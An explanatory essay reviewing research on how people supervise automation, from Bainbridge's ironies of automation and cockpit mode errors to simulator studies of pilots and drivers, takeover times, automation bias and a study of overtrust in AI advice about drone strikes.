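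Large-scale testing can expose some of those errors. If a system gets through *n* independent trials without failing, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a car's software causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would need about 300 million miles without one. A large fleet can drive that far, but engineers cannot test a missile-defence system in even one realistic battle in advance. Test results also apply only to similar conditions, and only until the software changes. Borning cites an estimate that 20 to 50 per cent of repairs introduce a new error.

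### Systems that learn from examples

Parnas and Borning were mostly concerned with programs whose rules people had written out. A learned system learns its behaviour from examples, which weakens the argument that software fails in situations its designers did not foresee. Its training can cover far more situations than a committee could list, and it can often handle new ones that resemble them. A language model given the radar reports of 1960 might well suggest that the echoes came from the moon, even though nobody had programmed it to do so.

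But machine learning makes the argument from specification stronger. The designers choose the examples and the measure of success, and the training process produces the rule. They usually have no complete specification against which to prove the program correct, and they cannot tell from reading it which situations it will handle. If nearly all the lorries in a car's training pictures were upright, only a test will show whether the car recognises one lying on its side, and someone has to think of that test.

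Parnas had a similar complaint about the AI of his day, which relied on rules of thumb collected from experts: "One never knows when the program will fail." The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* would exclude AI from nuclear command systems because engineers cannot adequately assure that it will work. The paper would even replace ordinary software with simpler hardware where the hardware is easier to assure.

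This argument is strong where one failure could be catastrophic and nobody can rehearse the real conditions. It is weaker for automated cars, which meet unusual situations every day and whose makers can count the results. In either case, software that can handle more situations may leave its supervisor with failures that are rarer but harder to predict, so nobody can tell her in advance which cases to watch.

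## Why people supervise automation badly

The fewer failures an automated system has, the less practice its supervisor gets at handling them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) builds a theory of supervision around this problem, drawing mainly on industrial plants and partly on aircraft. Bainbridge pointed out that designers who want to replace operators because they consider them unreliable also make mistakes, and can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator is left with the other tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection, chosen without regard to human abilities. They usually include watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both harder.

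### Taking over without practice

An experienced operator who wants to raise the temperature of a chemical process makes a few well-timed adjustments, and the temperature moves smoothly to the new level. A beginner overshoots, overcorrects and sends the temperature swinging around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. She may also be unable to tell whether the temperature is swinging because the plant is failing or because she misjudged her last adjustment. And she usually takes over because something has already gone wrong, which is when she needs more skill than normal.

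Some operators seem to have understood this. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

An operator needs to know how the plant behaves to diagnose a fault, and people gain and keep that knowledge by using it. Bainbridge doubted that operators would understand or remember much from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Many supervisors in 1983 had run their plants by hand before automation, and she reported a concern that the automated plants depended on skills that later generations would never learn.

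The operator also has to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process and work out what was likely to happen next and what they would do about it. A supervisor who must take over suddenly hasn't done this, so she acts on very little information. Human-factors researchers call this loss of awareness and skill the *out-of-the-loop problem*. The name is confusing because the problem affects operators who are formally on the loop and have full power to intervene.

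A driver can presumably take in a motorway faster than an engineer can take in a refinery, so the half hour doesn't carry over to cars. But in both cases, someone who has not been following events needs time to catch up, and there is little time in an emergency.

Where a plant could fail within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response rather than a human takeover. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

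Automation can also help people handle a heavy workload. In research that Bainbridge cites, people controlled a single process better by hand, but in a simulated cockpit, where they had many other things to do, they performed better with an autopilot.

### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. To keep operators attentive, employers sometimes make them write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

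She called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible", which is too strong for some tasks. According to UC Santa Barbara, pilots in one study admitted to unrelated thoughts up to half of the time but still caught 75 per cent of the altitude crossings they had to monitor. However, an altitude crossing is a much more routine event than a serious fault.

A second objection to monitoring applies even if operators never get bored. Companies often install a computer because it can process more information than an operator can, and faster. The operator then cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge asked why human judgement should determine which results are acceptable if the company automated the decision because that judgement was not good enough.

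One answer to Bainbridge's objection is that bad results are often easier to recognise than good ones are to produce. A passenger who could not have planned the route can still see that the car is heading for a wall. The objection is more serious when the result is as hard to judge as the decision itself, for example when software picks out one suspect from thousands of phone records.

Automation can also hide a fault. If a tank starts to leak, a controller that keeps its level steady will let in more water as the leak grows. The level looks normal until the inlet valve is fully open, and by then the operator has a large leak to deal with instead of a small one. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

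She thought that operators might need the most training for the systems that least often require them to step in. Yet no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She also found it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the plant to provide intelligence. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the idea to the standard remedies, including training and procedures, which can also increase the problems they are supposed to reduce.

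### How an automation surprise arises

Operators can lose track of a system even when nothing has broken. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) used conversations with pilots, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies to explain how this happens in airliners. They built on earlier work with Charles Billings.

In their account, the trouble starts well before anyone is surprised, when the pilot makes a mode error or the system's internal logic and sensor readings cause it to change mode without a command from him. From then on, he has a false idea of what the aircraft will do. Crews generally discover this when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend, rather than from the displays. By then, they may have too little time to recover.

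Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

- The system acts without an immediately preceding command.
- The pilot's *mental model*, his understanding of how the system works, has gaps.
- The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

Every extra mode gives pilots more to learn. Some training managers said that courses covered certain basic modes and that pilots learned the rest on the job.

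Asaf Degani, who studies such systems, had a surprise of this kind in his own car. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. He then took an exit that led uphill into a curve and a busy junction, and lifted his foot to slow down. When his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control, which he had forgotten, started to drive the car again. The jolt made him lose control as the car sped into the junction, which happened to be empty at the time.

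The switches looked the same whether the cruise control was merely on or was engaged and waiting for the car to slow to 40. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told from the controls what would happen when he lifted his foot. Degani could have remembered pressing the button, but he and Andre argue that a driver should be able to read the mode from a display without relying on memory. That seems reasonable, since a driver could forget the mode after ten miles of driving by hand.

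A mode change on an autopilot panel can cause a similar surprise. The example below is simplified and does not describe a particular aircraft.

1. The pilot sets 10,000 feet in the altitude window and turns a wheel to select a climb of 2,000 feet per minute. The autopilot is in vertical-speed mode, and a label shows that it is armed to level off at the selected altitude.
2. At 9,300 feet the autopilot switches by itself to capture mode, in which it gradually flattens the climb. The label changes, but nobody has pressed anything and the pilot is talking to a controller.
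3. The controller asks for a faster climb, so the pilot turns the wheel to 3,000. In vertical-speed mode this would change only the rate of climb. In capture mode it also cancels the levelling-off and returns the autopilot to vertical-speed mode.
4. The window still shows 10,000 feet, but the autopilot is no longer armed to stop there. The aircraft climbs through 10,000 feet, and the pilot notices when he looks at the altimeter.

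This case meets all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions. The autopilot changed mode without a command, the pilot did not know that the wheel had a second function, and only a small label could have warned him.

Woods and Sarter prefer to describe events like this as breakdowns in coordination between the crew and the automation. When they confronted designers with such events, some answered that the system had "performed as designed" and that the pilots had behaved erratically. Treating this event as a coordination breakdown is more useful than blaming the pilot for misusing the autopilot or the designer for giving one wheel two functions, because it directs attention to what the pilot needed to know before he turned the wheel and how he could have learned it.

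Most of these breakdowns do no serious harm. Woods and Sarter heard that pilots and airlines coped in many ways, including by avoiding certain features altogether. But managing the automation tends to take more work when a flight becomes unusual or busy, which is also when pilots have the least attention to spare.

### When it makes sense to check less

When an operator misses a fault and an accident follows, people often call the operator complacent. The psychologist Neville Moray thought this was frequently unfair. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes a passage in which he and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". An operator with several things to watch has to neglect some of them at any moment, and it seems sensible to look least often at the one that hardly ever fails.

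Even an operator who uses her attention as well as she can will take longer to notice faults when they are rarer. Suppose that each check does *k* units of harm by taking her attention away from other work. Faults occur *f* times an hour, and each does *L* units of harm for every hour that it goes unnoticed. If she checks every *T* hours, a fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average. The total harm per hour is then *k*/*T* + *fLT*/2, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*k*/*fL*). If faults become 100 times rarer, she should check a tenth as often, and she will then take ten times as long, on average, to notice a fault.

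*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. This is consistent with operators rationing their attention rather than being lazy.

A late response therefore does not prove complacency. An investigator would also have to show that the operator checked less often than a sensible person would have. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, worked out such a standard for a flight simulation where a computer did one of several tasks. In their model, unlike the calculation above, the best pattern of checking did not depend on how reliable the automation was. By this standard, people with consistently reliable automation monitored it inefficiently,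 so the defence that they were checking rationally looks weaker. But these people's monitoring became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that they had grown complacent.

The defence also assumes that operators know roughly how often the system fails, which they can't learn quickly from experience. By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free trials, a driver who has made 300 trips without a fault can conclude, with about 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than one trip in 100 will go wrong. One faulty trip in 100 would be a terrible record for a car, but 300 trips without a fault might feel like proof that the system works. Operators may also weigh effort against risk differently from the people they protect. A tired driver may think a check is a waste of effort when a passenger would want it done.

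### When a supervisor adds more errors than she removes

All this suggests that *c*, the share of the computer's errors that a supervisor corrects, will fall as the computer improves. With *e* again as the computer's error rate and *w* as the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overrules, the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

The first part covers the errors she misses and the second covers the errors she adds. The figures below are invented to show what could happen over 10,000 decisions.

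| Computer's errors (*e*) | *c* | *w* | Errors corrected | Errors added | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 70% | 2% | 700 | 180 | 480 (4.8%) |
| 200 (2%) | 50% | 1% | 100 | 98 | 198 (1.98%) |
| 50 (0.5%) | 20% | 1% | 10 | about 100 | about 140 (1.4%) |

The supervisor cuts errors by about half with the worst computer, makes almost no difference with the middle one, and nearly triples the number of errors with the best one. She would do harm with the best computer even if she caught all 50 of its mistakes, because she adds about 100 errors.

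To do more good than harm, she must be more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a correct one. That ratio is 9 with the worst computer, 49 with the middle one and 199 with the best. The last ratio is very hard to reach for someone who is out of practice and seldom looks at the display.

But *w* may fall as well. An inattentive supervisor will rarely overrule any decision, correct or not, and she can't add errors if she never overrules a correct one. With the best computer, she prevents as many errors as she adds if she overrules about one in 1,000 correct decisions. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that supervising an excellent computer does harm. Researchers try to measure both *c* and *w* in experiments on automated advice.

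The average error rate can also be misleading. A car's computer might be wrong in only 0.5 per cent of its decisions overall, but in 10 per cent of those it makes in fog and almost none in clear weather. A driver who overrules it only in fog could remove many errors, but only if the driver knows that the computer is less reliable there.

### A veto over killing

Counting all errors as equally bad may be roughly right for a pilot. If he disconnects a sound autopilot and loses control, he can kill as many people as he would have saved by catching a real fault. But an officer who can only veto air strikes can prevent killings and cannot directly cause an additional one. If she wrongly uses her veto, the result is a missed target.

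Suppose a wrongful strike is *K* times as bad as a missed target. Her veto does more good than harm if *e* × *c* × *K* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *w*. With the best computer in the table, *K* only has to be about ten. Many people would set it much higher if the wrongful strike killed a family and the missed target was a parked lorry. So an officer who would be useless or even harmful as a pilot could still be worth having as a check on strikes.

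The size of *K* depends on what the missed target does next. If the target is a missile heading for a city, a wrong veto may lead to more deaths than a wrongful shot, and the officer is in much the same position as the pilot.

The argument for the veto also assumes that the army would use the same computer with or without the officer. Commanders might accept a less accurate one because she is there to catch its mistakes. Suppose they accept an error rate of 2 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, and she vetoes a fifth of the wrongful strikes. Out of 10,000 proposed strikes, 160 wrongful ones would go ahead, compared with 50 if the army had used the better computer without her.

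## Simulator experiments with pilots and drivers

Simulator experiments give direct estimates of *c*, the share of the computer's errors that a supervisor corrects, though each estimate holds only for one kind of error in one kind of cockpit. In one well-known experiment, *c* was one in five. Experiments can also distinguish people who never saw the problem from those who saw it but did nothing or acted too late.

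### What pilots knew about their automation

Since the 1980s, airliners have had a *flight management system*, a computer that guides the aircraft along a route the pilots type in. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well pilots understood it. Twenty airline pilots, one at a time, flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a ground trainer for the Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had experience in computerised cockpits, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. The researchers built the flight around situations that had troubled pilots in an earlier survey and in training, and asked the pilots questions during it.

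Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. Most of them struggled with rarer situations. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. The answer depends on the autothrottle, which controls engine power:

1. When the pilot presses a button to begin the takeoff, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward to takeoff power.
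2. Below 64 knots, it keeps driving the levers to that setting. If the pilot pulls them back, they move forward again.
3. From 64 knots, the pilot can move the levers freely.

A pilot who wants to abort a takeoff at 40 knots must disconnect the autothrottle, or the engines may return to takeoff power during braking. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left this step out. Three of them realised their mistake when the researchers asked directly about the autothrottle, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand "just in case". One of the four who gave the right answer did not know why the step mattered.

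These were spoken answers. In a real aborted takeoff, a pilot would probably feel the levers pushing forward and might respond, so the result may exaggerate how many would fail to stop. But most of the pilots could not have predicted what the autothrottle would do and would have had to work it out during an emergency.

During the approach, the researchers cut off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator and guidance bars vanished from the main display, but the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at that display. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to warn pilots. That seems right, since a pilot has to remember what should be on the screen to notice that it is missing.

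Experience helped with basic operation. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on the mode that would follow a new target they had typed in, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge of rare situations, and some had been unaware of these gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this", one participant said afterwards. Pilots can get through ordinary flights with a few familiar methods, so they may go years without finding out what they have misunderstood.

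A larger written test showed similar gaps. For *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain events in which the automation worked as designed but surprised the crew, and analysed 178 questionnaires. When an aircraft overshot the radio beam aligned with the runway after a sharp turn, 83 per cent of the pilots gave only sound explanations. When an aircraft on a computer-planned descent missed its altitude restrictions, just 21 per cent did. In another question, an aircraft entered capture mode, the pilot selected a new altitude, and the aircraft kept climbing without levelling off. About half the pilots explained this correctly, and 42 per cent gave no acceptable explanation.

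Pilots with more flying hours did no better on this test. It was easier than a real flight because the pilots didn't have to act while answering, but harder because they had no displays to consult.

Sarter and Woods also tested pilots in a simulator of the Airbus A320, a more heavily automated aircraft, in *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent* (2000). The pilots flew a complete mission with the normal tasks of a flight. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred, and pilots seemed more likely to step in late or not at all when the automation did something they did not want. Sarter and Woods suggested this was because the aircraft did more without commands and its systems were more closely linked.

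### Looking at the problem and doing nothing

A pilot can miss a wrong mode by never looking at the label that shows it, or by looking at it without understanding what it means. *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, used recordings of pilots' eye movements to tell these apart. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, who flew only the Boeing 747-400, spent an hour flying from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator, with an experimenter as co-pilot. The planted events included false mode labels and a lost glideslope.

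In one event, the researchers put the cruising aircraft into a mode called VNAV ALT, which would hold its present altitude instead of starting the descent automatically at the planned point, as the correct mode, VNAV PTH, would. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the correct mode in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the VNAV ALT label but did not change the mode. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why it had happened.

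Telling those nine pilots to look at the label more often would probably have done little good. They may not have known what VNAV ALT would do, or they may have been thinking about something else while looking at it. Mumaw and Billman point out that eye-tracking alone cannot distinguish these explanations. The mistake was also fairly mild, because a late descent is usually easy to correct. Pilots might check more carefully for a mode that could fly them into a hill.

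Real crews also miss what their automation is doing. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) examined pilots' reports of automation surprises from 2012 and found that air traffic controllers had noticed 63 per cent of the course deviations before the pilots did.

Drivers made a similar mistake with a far more obvious hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), 106 drivers supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation in three test-track experiments. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to intervene to avoid. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers also tried telling drivers explicitly about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed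 while looking at the object.

The researchers concluded that these drivers had seen the object but had not understood that they needed to act. A driver who expects the car to brake has no reason to brake herself until it is clear that the car won't, and by then it may be too late. A camera that tracked only drivers' gaze would have classified all 21 as attentive.

Some drivers may also have braked later than they would on a public road because they assumed the researchers would not let them hit anything dangerous. Still, the other 55 drivers avoided a crash, so *c* was 72 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the pilots in the wrong cruise mode. The two tasks differ too much to compare pilots with drivers directly, but it makes sense that people would recognise a car in their path more readily than the wrong letters in a label.

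### Which flying skills fade

A supervisor who notices a fault still needs the skill to deal with it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots had nearly 18,000 flying hours on average, most of them in automated aircraft. Only two said they practised with all the flying aids off at least sometimes, and none practised navigating without the computer.

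Their hand-flying held up well. On the arrival, each of the 16 pilots had three courses, three speeds and three altitudes to keep to. With the autopilot on, they never went off course, and they strayed by more than 10 knots on four of 48 speed assignments and by more than 300 feet on one of 48 altitude assignments. With the autopilot and guidance off, they went off course on one assignment and exceeded the same limits on seven speed assignments and five altitude assignments. The differences were not statistically significant. These results do not show the decline Bainbridge described, in which an expert who has spent years watching a screen controls a process like a beginner.

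Her concern about operators' knowledge looks better founded. When the pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and charts instead of the computer, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

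The researchers also planted three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots reached each stage.

| Planted fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Avoided the resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 4 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
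| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 1 |

Pilots noticed that something was wrong in 47 of the 48 cases but avoided the resulting error in only 15. When the airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots slowed the aircraft so much that they set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column when the aircraft is close to a stall. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times. Most eventually worked out the cause, so the main problem was that they noticed or diagnosed the fault too late.

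The lagging altimeter shows the opposite danger, in which a person overrules a computer that is right. The flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer along the planned path, gave better guidance than the altimeter, but 12 pilots disregarded it and followed the altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. They were all five who had not checked the other altimeters and seven of the 11 who had. Errors like this one make up *w*. Experiments on surprise seldom measure it, because researchers usually plant errors in the automation and count how many people miss them, rather than giving people a misleading reason to distrust the automation.

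The faults were harder to handle than they would usually be in service, because the researchers had disabled the warnings and told the co-pilot not to point out problems or suggest solutions. They tested each pilot only once, so they relied on the pilots' accounts of their early training to infer that skills had faded. In an older experiment that supports this inference, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept most of their skill at the controls but lost much of their grasp of procedures.

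Casner and colleagues asked pilots what they were thinking about roughly every two minutes, to find out whether they were following the automation. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on and 7 per cent with the aids off. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, but in a sample of 16 this is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.1 to 0.8. Daydreaming may have let the skills fade, but pilots with weaker skills may also have daydreamed more.

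### The same emergency with and without warning

Airline pilots often practise emergencies that they know are coming. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, examined how much worse pilots perform when the emergency is unexpected. The emergency was a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, a pilot must lower the nose, although the aircraft loses height as a result.

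Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from eight upsets in a moving simulator in the Netherlands. Four of these were stalls, and each pilot repeated the last one until he got it right. The researchers then put every pilot through the same stall twice. In this stall, a sudden tailwind took 75 knots off the airspeed in five seconds, while the simulator adjusted the controls to raise the nose without the pilot's knowledge.

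In one trial, the pilots knew the stall would come as they crossed a landmark. In the other, they believed the experiment had moved on to illusions of balance. Just as the stall began, the researchers asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale next to the throttles, so they looked away from the instruments. Some pilots had the surprise trial first and others had it second, so practice alone could not explain the difference.

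The researchers used the simulator's records to score four parts of the standard recovery:

- whether the pilot disconnected the autothrottle first;
- whether he began by pushing the nose down, without large movements of the other controls;
- whether he kept it down long enough to avoid further stall warnings;
- whether he used the trim to help.

Pilots had significantly more difficulty following the procedure when the stall surprised them, although they had practised stall recoveries earlier in the same session. Landman and colleagues think that surprised pilots must replace their picture of what is happening before the right procedure comes to mind, and that stress makes this harder. *Keep Calm and Reframe*, a later article for practitioners by Landman, Groen and colleagues, adds that even a minor surprise can lead pilots to act on reflex instead of analysing the situation.

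Comparing each pilot with himself removes differences in ability, which makes this one of the better-controlled experiments on surprise. But the pilots were also looking away when they were surprised, so distraction may explain part of the result. Surprise and distraction often occur together in practice, since pilots are frequently busy with something else when the autopilot surprises them. The experiment suggests that pilots will handle an emergency less well if they don't expect it, even when they know the procedure. It did not test whether they notice an automation failure.

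### Taking back the wheel

Unlike the drivers on Victor's test track, drivers of a level 3 car don't have to watch the road until the car prompts them to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to resume control when there was no emergency (*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2017). The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds. They took longer, and their times varied more, when they had been reading.

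A driver who took 26 seconds to take over may have felt no need to hurry, so that time doesn't show how long the same driver would take in an emergency. But a car that signals for a takeover well before a motorway exit has to leave enough time for drivers who don't hurry.

Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to resume control. Drivers took longer when the situation was less urgent, they were using a handheld device, the car gave only a visual alert, or it was their first takeover in the experiment.

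Studies usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver first takes hold of the wheel, steers or brakes. Someone who grabs the wheel within two seconds may not yet know whether there is a car in the next lane. So although the average of 2.7 seconds is shorter than the several seconds' notice that level 3 cars must give, drivers may not be ready in time. For the same reason, urgent alerts may speed up takeovers without improving them.

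The slowest drivers also matter more than the average. If a car gives eight seconds' notice, a driver who takes seven seconds is as safe from missing the deadline as one who takes two, while one who takes nine is too late. Takeover times tend to bunch at the low end, with a long tail of slow responses, and a convenient way to model this is to assume that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. If the median time is *m*, the standard deviation of the logarithms is *s* and the car gives *D* seconds' notice, the share of drivers who miss the deadline is

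1 − Φ(ln(*D*/*m*)/*s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The numbers below are invented, with eight seconds' notice in both cases.

| Alert | Median takeover time | Mean takeover time | Spread (*s*) | Late in 1,000 takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 seconds | 3.4 seconds | 0.5 | 25 |
| B | 2.5 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 0.7 | 48 |

Drivers' median and mean response times are both shorter with alert B, but nearly twice as many drivers respond late, so a carmaker that compared only averages would choose the more dangerous alert.

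Small experiments are badly suited to finding drivers who take over late. If all 20 people in an experiment take over in time, the true failure rate could still be up to about 15 per cent, by the 3/*n* rule. Engineers would need about 3,000 takeovers without a late one to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 will be late. At a rate of one in 1,000, a fleet with 100,000 takeovers a day would still have 100 late ones. Whether a late takeover leads to a crash depends on what the car does until the driver takes over.

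### How the laboratory distorts the results

Planted failures are so frequent in simulator experiments that a pilot who has met one odd event is likely to watch for another, so the results overstate how well people catch failures. Zhang's finding that drivers respond faster after an earlier takeover supports this. Victor's drivers had half an hour of smooth driving before the obstacle appeared, which is more realistic, but a commuter may drive for months without trouble and stop expecting it.

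Being watched by researchers probably has the same effect. A pilot with an observer behind his seat is less likely to let his attention drift, and the 20 per cent figure for unrelated thoughts reported by Casner's pilots may be low for a long night flight. The participants were also volunteers, and pilots who felt unsure of their skills may have stayed away.

Other features of the experiments make people look worse. Researchers choose events they expect to cause difficulty, as Sarter and Woods did. Their finding that one pilot in five corrected the wrong cruise mode is therefore an estimate for a hard case, and pilots may catch a much larger share of errors in ordinary flying. Some participants may also try less hard because nobody can die in a simulator.

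Testing people without a normal co-pilot also makes them look worse. If each of two pilots had a 20 per cent chance of catching a fault and their chances were independent, at least one would catch it 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent of the time. The real improvement is probably smaller, because two pilots with the same training and displays will tend to miss the same things.

Small samples make the results imprecise without biasing them. When four of 20 pilots correct a mode, the true share could plausibly be from 8 to 42 per cent. For the 28 per cent of drivers who crashed on the test track, the range is about 19 to 39 per cent. These figures are precise enough to reject the idea that nearly everyone catches such errors, but too rough for an airline to judge whether a new display has raised *c* from 20 to 30 per cent.

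The distortions probably do not cancel out. The experiments likely overestimate how well people notice a rare failure, because frequent failures and the presence of researchers make participants more alert. They may underestimate how well airline crews handle a failure once someone has noticed it, because crews normally have a second pilot and working alarms. A driver has no second person at the controls, so there is less reason to expect drivers to handle failures better on the road than on the test track.

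## Experiments on following automated advice

Experiments on automated advice can measure both kinds of supervisor error, missing the computer's mistakes and overruling its correct decisions. In some, people follow a computer even though their own instruments contradict it, while in others they disregard a computer that is more accurate than they are.

People can follow wrong advice without relying on it too much. Suppose a nurse chooses the right dose in 80 cases out of 100 and a program does so in 95, and she has no way to check it. She will get the most doses right by following it every time, including the five times it is wrong. An experiment shows automation bias only if the participants had better evidence than the program's recommendation, or at least good reason to doubt it.

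### Failures that the automation missed

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate was constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

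After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were catching about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for those whose automation varied in reliability. Some participants in the constant group had automation that performed badly the whole time, so a good record can't fully explain why the group stopped checking. Perhaps nothing happened to make them reconsider how often to look.

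The better routine detected 87.5 per cent of malfunctions. If a person catches a third of those it misses, the two together detect about 92 per cent. A routine that alternates between 87.5 and 56 per cent detects only about 72 per cent on average, but a person who catches four-fifths of those it misses brings the total to about 94 per cent. A person working with the alternating routine may therefore have missed fewer malfunctions. This calculation is rough because the one-third figure is an average across good and bad steady automation.

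Participants detected malfunctions very efficiently when watching for them was the only task, regardless of how the automation behaved. A later version of the experiment put the automated task in the centre of the screen, and people still monitored steady automation badly. Their poor monitoring seems to have had more to do with their other tasks than with where they had to look.

### Wrong instructions in the cockpit

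In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when an automated aid misses events or gives wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the experiment to the industry. Eighty student volunteers flew a basic simulator. Half had only the instruments, and the rest also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The instruments were always right, but the aid occasionally failed to announce an event or recommended the wrong response.

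When the aid gave no prompt, students who had it missed 41 per cent of the events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. When its recommendation conflicted with the instruments, they followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time. This is automation bias, because they had the correct evidence in front of them.

Aviation Today said the result should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But these comparisons cover only the events on which the aid failed, so they do not show that such an aid does harm over a whole flight. The task was also easy enough that students without the aid caught 97 per cent of those events. A tired pilot in bad weather might miss many more without help.

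Professional pilots also followed a false warning. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had 25 pilots of computerised airliners fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. In one event, a message reported an engine fire while the engine's other indications stayed normal. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down.

That decision had some merit, because an airliner can fly on one engine but may not survive an uncontrolled fire. A pilot might reasonably accept many needless shutdowns to avoid ignoring one real fire. Still, checking the other indications would have taken only a moment. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but the simulator had not shown. A pilot who tells an investigator that several instruments confirmed a fire may therefore be sincerely mistaken.

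The researchers also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable anyway double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not announced and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Both crew members may have missed the same things because they relied on the same aid, or each may have expected the other to check.

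### Reversing a decision to strike

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed participants in a simulated drone mission a rapid series of images, some marked as enemies and others as civilians. Participants then saw one of the images again without its mark and decided from memory whether it showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in more than half of the cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

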